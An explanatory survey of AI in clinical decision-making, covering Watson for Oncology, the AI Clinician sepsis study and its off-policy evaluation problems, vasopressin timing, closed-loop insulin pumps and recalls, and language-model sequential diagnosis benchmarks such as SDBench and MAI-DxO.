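The documents attributed the bad advice to Watson's training, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. Engineers at IBM and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it on a few hypothetical patients instead of real ones, using the recommendations of a few specialists rather than guidelines as the correct answers. IBM had said that the advice was based on data from real patients.

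Training on expert opinion avoids confounding by indication, because the program doesn't have to infer from patient records which drugs worked. But a program trained this way can at best reproduce the experts' judgement, including their habits and their reliance on drugs their hospital can afford. If it learns from only a few invented patients, it will also be used on many real patients who resemble none of them. IBM has since stopped selling Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

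### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Suppose the woman with the hip operation goes into septic shock, in which sepsis drives blood pressure dangerously low, and moves to intensive care. Her doctors can raise the pressure with intravenous fluid, which fills the blood vessels but can collect in the lungs. They can also use vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the vessels but can cut off blood to some tissues. Guidelines weakly recommend a first dose of fluid and don't specify when to start vasopressors (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026), and practice varies widely.

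In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to find better doses with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which sequence of actions earns the most reward. A program can learn a board game by playing millions of rounds and losing most of them, but nobody could let it learn that way on patients. The team instead trained the AI Clinician on 80% of 17,083 past intensive care stays at a Boston teaching hospital. They tested it on the other 20%, then on 79,073 stays at 128 other American hospitals.

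The AI Clinician study divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps. It described the patient at each step with 48 items, including age, pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and treatments so far. A clustering program sorted these snapshots into 750 groups of similar patients, called "states". The possible actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The only reward came at the end, and was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not.

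From the records, the team counted how often patients in one state, given one combination of doses, had moved to each other state four hours later. With those probabilities the program could calculate what each action is worth:

value of action a in state s = sum over next states s′ of [probability of s′ given s and a × (reward in s′ + 0.99 × value of s′)].

The 0.99 makes later outcomes count slightly less than earlier ones. The program starts with random choices, calculates their values, switches to the best action in every state, and repeats the last two steps until the choices stop changing. The result is a policy, a rule that gives one action for each state.

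Even 17,083 stays provide limited data for each treatment choice. The training stays contain roughly 200,000 snapshots, spread across 18,750 pairs of state and action (750 × 25). That is about ten per pair, and far fewer for doses that doctors rarely use. The team therefore removed transitions seen fewer than five times, so that the program could recommend only treatments that doctors had tried on similar patients.

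On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Doctors in the 128 hospitals gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the AI's policy would have given them 30% of the time. The team estimated the value of the doctors' policy at 56.9 and the AI's at 84.5. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses had happened to match the AI's recommendations.

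### Judging a policy from old records

Both of those findings come from patients whom the AI Clinician never treated. Estimating how a new policy would have done, from records made under an old one, is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, extends the weights from the example of the 200 patients to a whole sequence of decisions. At each step it divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that the doctors would. Then it multiplies the ratios together:

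weight of a record = (new₁ / doctors₁) × (new₂ / doctors₂) × … × (new₁₈ / doctors₁₈).

If the new policy always picks one particular dose at each step, a patient's record gets zero weight when the doctor gave a different dose at any step. If doctors agreed with the policy 80% of the time, independently at each step, only 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, of 18-step records would match throughout. Of the 3,417 Boston stays kept for testing, about 60 would remain, each representing about 55 stays. A few more or fewer deaths among those 60 would change the conclusion about the policy.

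Gottesman and colleagues measured this problem in a similar program, which they trained on the same Boston database. Their paper came out some months before the AI Clinician's, and three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote it. Only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a record that matched the program's policy throughout. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 overall. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

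The patients who remain are also unrepresentative. They tend to be people who were never very ill, because a short, uneventful stay offers few chances for the doctors' decisions to differ from the policy's. In one of the team's tests, the best policy appeared to be never giving anyone fluid or vasopressors, because the only records that matched it were those of patients who hadn't needed either.

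To avoid discarding records, the AI Clinician's developers softened its policy so that it picked its preferred action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time. This keeps every record in the calculation, but records where the clinician's action differed from the preferred one count for very little. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, one such mismatch cuts a record's weight by a factor of more than 2,000, other things being equal.

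The AI's score of 84.5 should have raised suspicion. Stays in the Boston data averaged about 14 steps, and 0.99¹⁴ is 0.87, so a typical patient's reward can't be worth more than about 87 even if nobody dies. By that conversion, the doctors' score of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% who died in hospital. The AI's score would correspond to a rate between 1% and 2%. It is more likely that the method overestimated the policy's value than that better doses of fluid and vasopressor would nearly eliminate deaths from sepsis.

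The other finding, that patients did best when their doses matched the AI's, is weaker still. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between the dose given and the dose their own program recommended, and found the same U shape, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. They got much the same U for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, which is confounding by indication again. Most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so a large gap mostly meant a very sick patient.

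Confounding can also distort what a program learns. Gottesman and colleagues' program tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the program learned to favor an approach doctors had hardly ever tried. Its advice was also unstable. When the team sorted patients into 100 groups twice, from different random starts, the two resulting versions of the program agreed on treatment only 26% of the time.

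### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noticed that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions its developers had built. They then built their own version from the data of 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. It advised no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours.

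They traced such behaviour partly to the program's design. The reward depends only on survival, so the program gets no reward for restoring blood pressure. Four-hour steps are also too long for a drug that acts almost immediately. If a patient's pressure collapses and a doctor restores it with a vasopressor within the same four hours, the average for that step may look normal, and the program may learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure.

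Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that Jeter and colleagues had used a fraction of the patients and a different model, and had drawn conclusions from a single odd case. That objection is fair, so the example of the untreated patient shows little about the original system. Komorowski and colleagues defended the survival reward by citing trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels did not increase survival and sometimes reduced it. They accepted that four-hour intervals were coarse.

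Their answer about the no-drug policy is less convincing. They explained that importance sampling scores such a policy only on the healthiest patients, so its value can't be compared with those of other policies. They added that the AI's policy differs greatly from giving no drugs, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors use. But the method also scores the AI's policy mainly on patients whose doctors agreed with it, and nobody can tell from the records how those patients differ from the rest. To show that the advice was not exotic, the developers also reported that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states, which means that at most 5% had received it in the other 237.

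They also ran 2.5 million simulated patients through their model, and 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% of real patients. However, the simulated patients got the treatments that doctors usually give, so the test shows that the model reproduces the outcomes of ordinary care, but not that it can predict what happens when care changes.

The two sides agreed that the system should not yet dose patients. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" and would need prospective testing. A later experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used the AI Clinician's doses in 24 patient scenarios to study how advice affects prescribing, but it did not test whether the advice was good. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of the wider field, found that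 most of the evidence on AI for fluid treatment still came from old patient records.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) also used off-policy evaluation to compare AI recommendations with the original doctors' prescriptions, but it used expert ratings of each treatment option to judge the choices critical care physicians made in its experiment. Expert ratings avoid confounding by indication, but they bring back Watson's problem, because they substitute a panel's opinion for what would have happened to the patient.

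### When to start vasopressin

The most prominent successor to the AI Clinician addresses a much narrower question, which is when to give vasopressin to patients in septic shock. Doctors often add this second vasopressor when norepinephrine isn't enough, but nobody knows the best time to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement learning model on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 others. Saria, the developer of TREWS, is a coauthor.

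The design addresses several of the old objections. The model decides only whether to start vasopressin, and it does so every hour instead of every four. Its reward combines survival with blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate. The team also checked the result with a second method, which weights patients by how likely they were to get the treatment, as in the 200-patient example.

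The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of the patients in the outside hospitals, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting earlier, when patients were on a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 when doctors started it. When the doctors' decisions matched the model's, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

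That result is fragile. It was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, gave the parts of the reward equal weight, or discounted later outcomes a little more steeply (odds ratio 0.91). The data also left out where the infection was and how soon doctors drained or removed its source, both of which matter a great deal for survival. The team calculated that an unrecorded factor linked to both following the rule and the risk of death could explain the whole benefit if each link amounted to about 46%. One candidate, which the team mentions, is that doctors who start vasopressin early may be watching the patient more closely. The same may have been true of the doctors who answered a sepsis alert quickly.

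*ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on reading AI studies, reports that patients given vasopressin or similar drugs in randomised trials died 0.95 times as often as others (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). It calls for caution because the model's apparent benefit is larger than those trials would suggest. The guide adds that timing might still matter, and the trials did not test the model's timing.

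The VASSPR trial directly tested when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched every month between two rules, with nurses starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.1 or waiting until it reached 0.4. Each hospital began with a randomly chosen rule. The trial planned to enrol about 2,050 patients up to July 2025, enough to detect a fall in the death rate from 33.0% to 27.6%. It doesn't involve the model, but a clear advantage for the early rule would make the model's advice much more believable.

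### Average benefit and one patient's response

A large trial by Peake and colleagues has already compared two approaches to fluids and vasopressors, randomising 1,000 people with early septic shock at 51 hospitals in three countries. One group got less fluid and earlier vasopressors, the direction in which the AI Clinician would have moved treatment on average, and the other got more fluid and later vasopressors. The early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid over the first day. Both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Survival was also similar, according to MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, a statement from the New Zealand institute that coordinated the trial there. Fluid on the lungs was rarer with early vasopressors (0.6% versus 5.0%).

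The trial doesn't refute the AI Clinician, which was supposed to give more fluid to some patients and less to others, because it shifted treatment the same way for everyone in its early-vasopressor group. But it does make an enormous gain from that average shift very unlikely, so any large benefit would have to come from choosing the right patients.

Whether software can recommend the right treatment for a patient depends on the difference between a drug's average effect and its effect on that patient, which trials tend to hide. Suppose that 40 of every 100 untreated patients die and 30 of every 100 treated patients die. The average treatment effect is ten fewer deaths per 100. The drug might save ten people and harm nobody, or it might save 25 people who would have died and kill 15 who would have lived. Both explanations produce the same trial results, because no patient is in both groups.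 A doctor treating one patient would want to know which explanation is true and, if it is the second, whether this patient is one of the 25 or one of the 15.

Researchers usually try to find out which patients a treatment helps by dividing them into subgroups. An earlier vasopressin trial, VASST, randomised 778 people with septic shock and found no survival benefit overall. But among those with less severe shock, 35.8% of the vasopressin group had died after 90 days, compared with 46.1% of the comparison group, according to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*. This result is a reason to test early vasopressin, as VASSPR does, but it is weak evidence on its own because a trial that finds no overall benefit can easily show a benefit in one subgroup by chance.

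Even a real subgroup effect is an average over the subgroup. The AI Clinician's 750 states are also subgroups, so its advice for the woman with the hip operation is whatever seemed to work best, on average, for past patients whose numbers were similar to hers. Smaller groups would resemble her more closely, but each would contain fewer records. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to this kind of software, says that fluids and vasopressors strongly affect outcomes on average, but that their effect on any one patient with sepsis is largely unknowable.

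If her doctors raise the vasopressor dose, they will see her blood pressure change within minutes and can adjust the dose again, much as a pump adjusts insulin to blood sugar. But they can't see whether the higher dose made her more likely to be alive in three months, which is the outcome the AI Clinician was designed to improve.

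## Automated insulin delivery

Insulin pumps already choose the dose of a dangerous drug for many people with diabetes and adjust it as the patient's condition changes, as the AI Clinician was meant to do for patients with sepsis. A pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day without a clinician approving any of them.

### Type 1 diabetes

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system has destroyed the cells that make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose (sugar) out of the blood, so the patient has to take insulin for life. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which over years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. If insulin runs out almost completely, acids called ketones build up in the blood (diabetic ketoacidosis), which can kill. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, coma and death.

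The right insulin dose depends on what the patient has eaten, how active they have been and whether they are ill, so it changes from hour to hour, too often for a doctor to set each dose. Long before pumps had algorithms, patients and parents measured glucose and worked out doses themselves. Automation has therefore replaced their calculations more than the doctor's work.

### How the loop works

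In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm on a pump or phone calculates how much insulin is needed, and the pump infuses it through a thin tube. *Closed-loop therapy* (Royston, Hovorka and Boughton, 2025) describes six approved systems, which adjust the dose every 5 to 10 minutes.

Most of the algorithms forecast glucose before choosing a dose. In simplified form, the forecast is

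forecast = glucose now + expected rise from food − (insulin still active × insulin sensitivity),

where insulin sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose. Suppose glucose is 210 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), one unit from an earlier dose is still working, and one unit lowers glucose by 50. With no food on the way, the forecast is 160. If the target is 110, the patient needs about one more unit. Leaving out the insulin still at work would double that dose, and such stacking of doses is a common cause of hypoglycaemia.

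Omnipod 5, a pump worn as a patch on the skin, forecasts glucose for the next 60 minutes, updates the forecast every five minutes, and releases very small doses of insulin. Medtronic's 780G instead sets the dose based on how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Both methods come from control engineering, which is also used to design thermostats and autopilots.

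Some systems also cap the rate of insulin delivery, and Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, has a separate module to prevent hypoglycaemia. If glucose doesn't respond to extra insulin as expected, Omnipod 5 can alert the user to check for a fault. If automated control stops working, the user can run the pump manually, or switch to injections if the pump itself has failed.

### The 2019 trial

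The main early evidence comes from the International Diabetes Closed Loop trial, which reported its results in 2019. Researchers at seven American university centres randomly assigned 168 people, aged 14 to 71, to use either Control-IQ or a pump and a sensor without an algorithm connecting them for six months. They measured "time in range", the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), a blood marker of average glucose over about three months.

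| | Closed loop | Pump and sensor only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 112 | 56 |
| Time in range before the trial | 61% | 59% |
| Time in range during the trial | 71% | 59% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL during the trial | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| HbA1c at the end | 7.1% | 7.4% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | 0 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis | 1 | 0 |

After statistical adjustment, the loop added 11 percentage points of time in range, or 2.6 hours a day. Its advantage was greatest towards the end of the night. At 5 a.m. the median time in range was 89% with the loop and 62% without it. Patients are usually asleep then, so they aren't eating, and those without a loop can't correct their dose.

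The trial was too small to show whether the loop prevents severe hypoglycaemia, an episode in which the patient needs someone else's help. Only seven of the 168 participants had had one in the previous year, so at that rate the researchers could have expected three or four to have one during the trial. The participants were also unusually well prepared, since 79% already used a pump.

In March 2019 the researchers found a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or give a wrong dose when delivery restarted. They switched off the algorithm for 33 participants, who ran their pumps manually for a median of two weeks until an update was ready. None of them came to serious harm from the error.

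### Everyday use and ketoacidosis

Results outside trials are similar. Royston and colleagues report an average time in range of 72% among more than 100,000 users of the 780G. Among Control-IQ users, the median rose from 64% to 74%. Children do less well. The median for Omnipod 5 users aged 2 to 17 was 61%, below the recommended 70%.

Ketoacidosis is the main safety concern. In *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis* (2025), Karges and colleagues studied 13,922 young people with type 1 diabetes. Those using a loop had about as many episodes of severe hypoglycaemia as those not using one and fewer comas from it, but more ketoacidosis. Families who choose a loop may differ from those who don't, but randomised trials also suggest a higher risk. The meta-analysis *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and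 Adolescents* reports eight cases of ketoacidosis in six trials, seven of them in the loop groups.

The algorithm doesn't seem to be causing the ketoacidosis. Pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so a kinked or dislodged tube can leave a patient with almost none within hours, whereas people on injections usually have a long-acting dose in their body. Failed tubing caused the only case in the 2019 trial. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* covers more than 500,000 days of use of CamAPS FX, a loop that runs on a phone. Users reported 13 cases of ketoacidosis. The loop was not running in six, and four were related to failed tubing. Users also reported 11 cases of severe hypoglycaemia, seven of which seemed to follow doses they gave themselves manually.

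### Doing without meal announcements

Nearly all approved systems are "hybrid", meaning the user still has to enter the carbohydrates in a meal before eating so that the pump can give a larger dose in advance. The early dose is needed because food can raise glucose within minutes, while insulin infused under the skin takes about an hour to reach its full effect. A system that responds only when the sensor shows the rise is already late.

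People often misjudge or forget the entry, according to *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, and Royston and colleagues report that up to half of adolescents skip or delay mealtime doses.

Newer algorithms are designed to work without meal entries. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes the first human trial of MiniMed Vivera, in which 24 adults with type 1 diabetes spent three weeks announcing every meal, three weeks announcing none and three weeks announcing when they liked. Time in range was 82.3%, 73.8% and 76.7%, respectively. With no announcements, participants spent about two fewer hours a day in range than with every meal announced, but no more time at dangerously low glucose. However, their diabetes was already well controlled, and the trial did not include people who struggle to control theirs, who may have the most to gain.

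An open-source system did better in a smaller study. *Fully closed-loop systems* reports that sixteen adolescents at a residential camp kept their glucose in range about 80% of the time whether or not they announced meals, but they spent only three days on each approach.

In October 2026, researchers led by the charity Breakthrough T1D published a standard for "fully closed-loop" systems. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, explains that a system must work without announcements of meals or exercise and keep glucose below 54 mg/dL for less than 1% of the time. Systems in the lowest class must also keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than half the time, which roughly equals 70% on the usual wider range. Vivera's 73.8% without announcements would be near that minimum. Systems in the top class must reach 90% in the narrower range. The standard also requires trials to show that users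 feel less burdened, so a developer can't qualify with a few devoted volunteers on low-carbohydrate diets.

### Type 2 diabetes

In type 2 diabetes, the body usually still makes insulin but responds to it poorly, and some patients need insulin treatment. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025) assigned 319 adults who were taking insulin for the disease to a loop or to their usual insulin for 13 weeks. Both groups wore a glucose sensor. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% with the loop and from 51% to 52% without it. HbA1c fell by 0.9 points with the loop and by 0.3 without it. One person in the loop group had severe hypoglycaemia. Tandem, which makes the system, paid for the trial.

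The FDA cleared another system, twiist, for type 2 diabetes in October 2026. In its main trial, HbA1c fell by 0.7 points from where the 307 participants had started, according to Bellini. Some of that fall might have come from the extra attention and the sensor, since HbA1c also fell by 0.3 points in the comparison group of the trial above. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 patients and found a gain of about 22 percentage points in time in range, or more than five hours a day.

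Full automation, with no input from the user, may also be easier in type 2 diabetes. In April 2026, Insulet, which makes Omnipod, began a trial of a system with no mealtime doses. MedTech Dive reports that the company started with type 2 because people with type 1 have a higher risk of hypoglycaemia and expect tighter control. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes an earlier study of 26 adults on dialysis, with an average age of 68. Their time in range was 53% on a fully closed loop and 38% on conventional treatment.

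### Faulty sensors and pumps

An automated insulin delivery system can work only as well as its sensor and tubing. Makers have reported many injuries linked to recently recalled devices, and the FDA put all of these recalls in its most serious class (FDA, *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*; FDA, *Insulin Pump Recall*; Newsroom America, *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps*, 2026).

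| Device | Fault | Serious injuries reported | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors | Readings lower than the true glucose | 860 by January 7, 2026 | 7 |
| Omnipod 5 pods | Torn tubing leaks insulin inside the pod | 476 by April 17, 2026 | 0 |
| Tandem Mobi pumps | False blockage alarms stop the insulin | 1,248 by October 28, 2026 | 0 |

These counts show which faults hurt people but not how often, because they don't include the number of users. The sensor figure also includes people who dose by hand. In a loop, a reading that is too low makes the algorithm hold back insulin that the patient needs. When insulin leaks, glucose rises, the algorithm orders more insulin, and some of that leaks too. The FDA warned that this could happen without any alarm.

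The Mobi fault came from a safety feature that stops insulin delivery when the pump detects a blockage and waits for the user to respond. In this case, the pump detected a blockage that wasn't there. An eye-screening program can default to referring a patient to a specialist, but an insulin pump has no default that safe, because stopping delivery protects against an overdose for an hour or so and then becomes dangerous.

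At least one fault was in the algorithm's software. The FDA lists a 2025 recall of a version of Control-IQ+. When glucose was above 255 mg/dL, a gap in sensor data could cause the software to miscalculate the glucose trend and deliver too much or too little insulin.

### Why rapid feedback makes this possible

Patients differ greatly in how they respond to insulin, yet software can dose it because it soon sees what each dose has done. Suppose three people have a glucose of 210, a target of 110 and no insulin still working. The pump's settings put one unit at 50 mg/dL for all of them, which is right only for the second. The calculated dose is two units. The table compares giving all of it at once with giving half, measuring again, and then giving half of the newly calculated dose each time:

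| True fall per unit | Glucose after the whole dose | After the first half-dose | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mg/dL | 150 | 180 | 159 | 144 |
| 50 mg/dL | 110 | 160 | 135 | 123 |
| 80 mg/dL | 50 | 130 | 114 | 111 |

The whole dose would put the third person in danger. With half-doses, all three move towards the target and none goes below it, although the settings are wrong for two of them. Insulin acts for hours, so a real pump can't wait for each dose to finish working and has to estimate how much is still active. Even so, frequent measurement makes up for a poor estimate of how the patient will respond, as long as each step is small.

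The pump must deliver insulin in small steps because it can't remove insulin it has already delivered. It can correct a slight excess by delivering less over the next hour, but a large excess requires the patient to eat sugar.

Some systems also learn how the individual responds to insulin. CamAPS FX starts with the user's weight and total daily dose, then adjusts its estimates of insulin sensitivity and of how long insulin stays active. Control-IQ instead uses settings programmed in advance, yet its users do about as well as those of the other systems. Much of the tailoring of treatment to the person therefore seems to come from feedback.

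The AI Clinician had no such feedback, because it learned from old records and aimed at survival at 90 days. A pump aims to keep a single number, glucose, within an agreed range. Glucose is only a stand-in for what patients care about, such as keeping their sight, but doctors have long known that lower average glucose means less damage to the eyes and kidneys.

### What patients and clinicians still do

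A person still has to handle events that the sensor can't detect in advance. Besides announcing meals, users tell many systems about exercise, which can lower glucose quickly, and about illness, which often raises the need for insulin. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" settings even in CamAPS HX, which works without meal announcements. Users also have to notice when the sensor's reading doesn't match how they feel, check it with a finger-prick test, and replace a failed sensor or tube. After the Karges study, the researchers advised closer checks for ketones, according to the German research centre DZD.

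Clinicians help patients choose a system, set any starting values it needs, and teach patients to recognise when insulin isn't getting through. Isaacs expects this teaching to remain necessary even with fully closed loops, though clinicians may have more time during visits for blood pressure and cholesterol.

The patient and clinician also choose the glucose target. CamAPS FX allows targets from 80 to 200 mg/dL, with a default of 104. Among its more than 8,600 users in the study of personal targets, higher targets were associated with less time in hypoglycaemia but also less time in range, which was below 70% for targets above 120 mg/dL. Someone who lives alone and no longer feels the warning signs of low glucose may reasonably accept less time in range. The algorithm can hold glucose near the chosen target, but the choice depends on how much the patient fears hypoglycaemia now compared with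 long-term damage from high glucose.

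## Language models on difficult diagnostic cases

Unlike an insulin pump, which controls one number and gets a new reading every few minutes, a doctor with a puzzling patient has to decide which facts to collect, and collecting each one takes time, money or some discomfort for the patient. Language models are now very good at naming the disease once somebody has written down the facts. Since 2025, several research teams have tested whether models can also choose and collect those facts.

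### Revising a suspicion one fact at a time

In sequential diagnosis, a doctor revises how likely each condition is after each answer or result, picks the next question or test, and stops when she knows enough to act.

Suppose the doctor treating the man with chest pain thinks there is a 10% chance of a clot in his lungs, and a blood test for clots comes back negative. How much this should change her mind depends on the result's likelihood ratio, which is how often people with the disease get that result divided by how often people without it do. If 9% of people with a clot test negative and 90% of people without one do, the ratio is 0.09 / 0.90, or 0.1. The ratio multiplies the odds of disease rather than the probability:

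odds before the test = 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111

odds after the test = 0.111 × 0.1 = 0.0111

probability after the test = 0.0111 / (1 + 0.0111) = 1.1%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 people like him, 100 have a clot. The test is negative for 9 of them and for 810 of the other 900, so 9 of the 819 people with a negative test, or 1.1%, have a clot.

Suppose the doctor had first asked about his long flight, and that the flight doubles the odds of a clot. Her estimate of his risk would have started at 18%, and the same negative result would have lowered it to 2.2%. If she scans everyone whose risk is above 2%, he gets a scan only if she asks about the flight. A vignette that already mentions the flight can't test whether a model would have asked.

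Researchers built computer programs to do this for kidney disease, pathology and trauma care decades ago, and some performed at expert level, as Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. But experts had to supply the probabilities that link findings to diseases, and few hospitals used the programs. A language model learns something like those probabilities from its training text.

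### A benchmark that reveals only what a player asks for

Nori's team at Microsoft built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) from 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The cases come from a long-running series in which doctors work through a real patient's illness, and the journal chooses them for their difficulty and teaching value. The doctor or model being tested sees only two or three sentences at the start. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina who has a fever, failing lungs, cloudy patches on his scans and unusually thick blood. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests by name, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

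A second language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and answers the player. It gives a test result only if the player has ordered that test, refuses vague requests such as "blood work", and doesn't interpret anything.

Players often want information that the published case doesn't contain. At first the gatekeeper replied "not available", but this let players infer that they had departed from the original doctors' workup. So the team had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fits the rest of the case, without telling the player that it is invented. A panel of physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems. None of the eight revealed the diagnosis.

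SDBench's invented test results probably create a problem, though a smaller one than they solve. Real tests sometimes turn up a harmless shadow or a borderline value that misleads doctors. Results written to fit the case are less likely to do this, so ordering an unnecessary test in SDBench costs money but seldom causes confusion.

A third model, the judge, compares the player's diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, meaning the patient's treatment would be largely the same. In the 2025 version the judge ran on OpenAI's o3, which also powered the best-scoring system, so an independent check was important. Physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five. In four of these, they thought the judge had been too strict.

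SDBench also totals the cost of each diagnosis, counting each round of questions as a $300 doctor's visit and pricing tests from the 2023 list of a large American health system. The total is meant to stop players from ordering every test. Price is a rough substitute for the other burdens of testing, since a cheap test may be painful and an expensive one harmless. In the emergency department, the time a test takes would often matter more than its price.

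### Five doctors played by one model

Microsoft's own player is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. It is a set of instructions that makes one language model act as a panel of five doctors:

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading conditions |
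| Dr. Challenger | Looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could disprove it |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that would add little |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent |

After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. In some versions, a separate step estimates the cost of each order, and the panel can then cancel the order.

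One case shows what the roles add. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 pursued a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, listed exposure to a poison in the hospital as a possibility in its first round. A question about hand sanitiser then revealed that the patient had drunk some, and a blood test confirmed it, for a total cost of $795.

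### How MAI-DxO and the doctors scored

Microsoft published a preprint in 2025 and a revised study in *Science* in October 2026. The 2026 figures below come from 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article about the revised study.

| Player | 2025: correct | 2025: cost per case | 2026: correct | 2026: cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians without outside resources | 20% | $2,963 | about 22% | not given |
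| Physicians with outside resources | not tested | not tested | about 36% | $4,725 |
| Model alone (o3 in 2025, GPT-5 in 2026) | 78.6% | $7,850 | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | not given | not given |

In 2025, Nori and colleagues reported that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as experienced doctors. The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years of practice, and the best of them solved 41% of their cases. The researchers told them not to use search engines, medical websites or language models, because the published cases are online and a search could have found the answers. This put the doctors at a disadvantage, since they can normally look things up. When Microsoft let doctors do so, their accuracy was about 36%, which reduced MAI-DxO's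 advantage from four times to a little over two.

The gap between MAI-DxO and the doctors shrank again when the patients' diseases were less rare. The 2026 study added 325 cases, which came from a major database of emergency admissions, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO solved about 80% of them, and the doctors about 47%. The gap is still large, but the trend suggests that part of the original gap came from the rarity of the diseases, which favors a system trained on text about all of them.

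All the doctors were generalists working alone, 17 of them in primary care. In practice, a family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to a specialist and isn't expected to finish the work-up. Nori and colleagues raise this and ask, without answering, whether the fair comparison for such a system is one physician or a whole hospital team. Neither version of the study tested a team.

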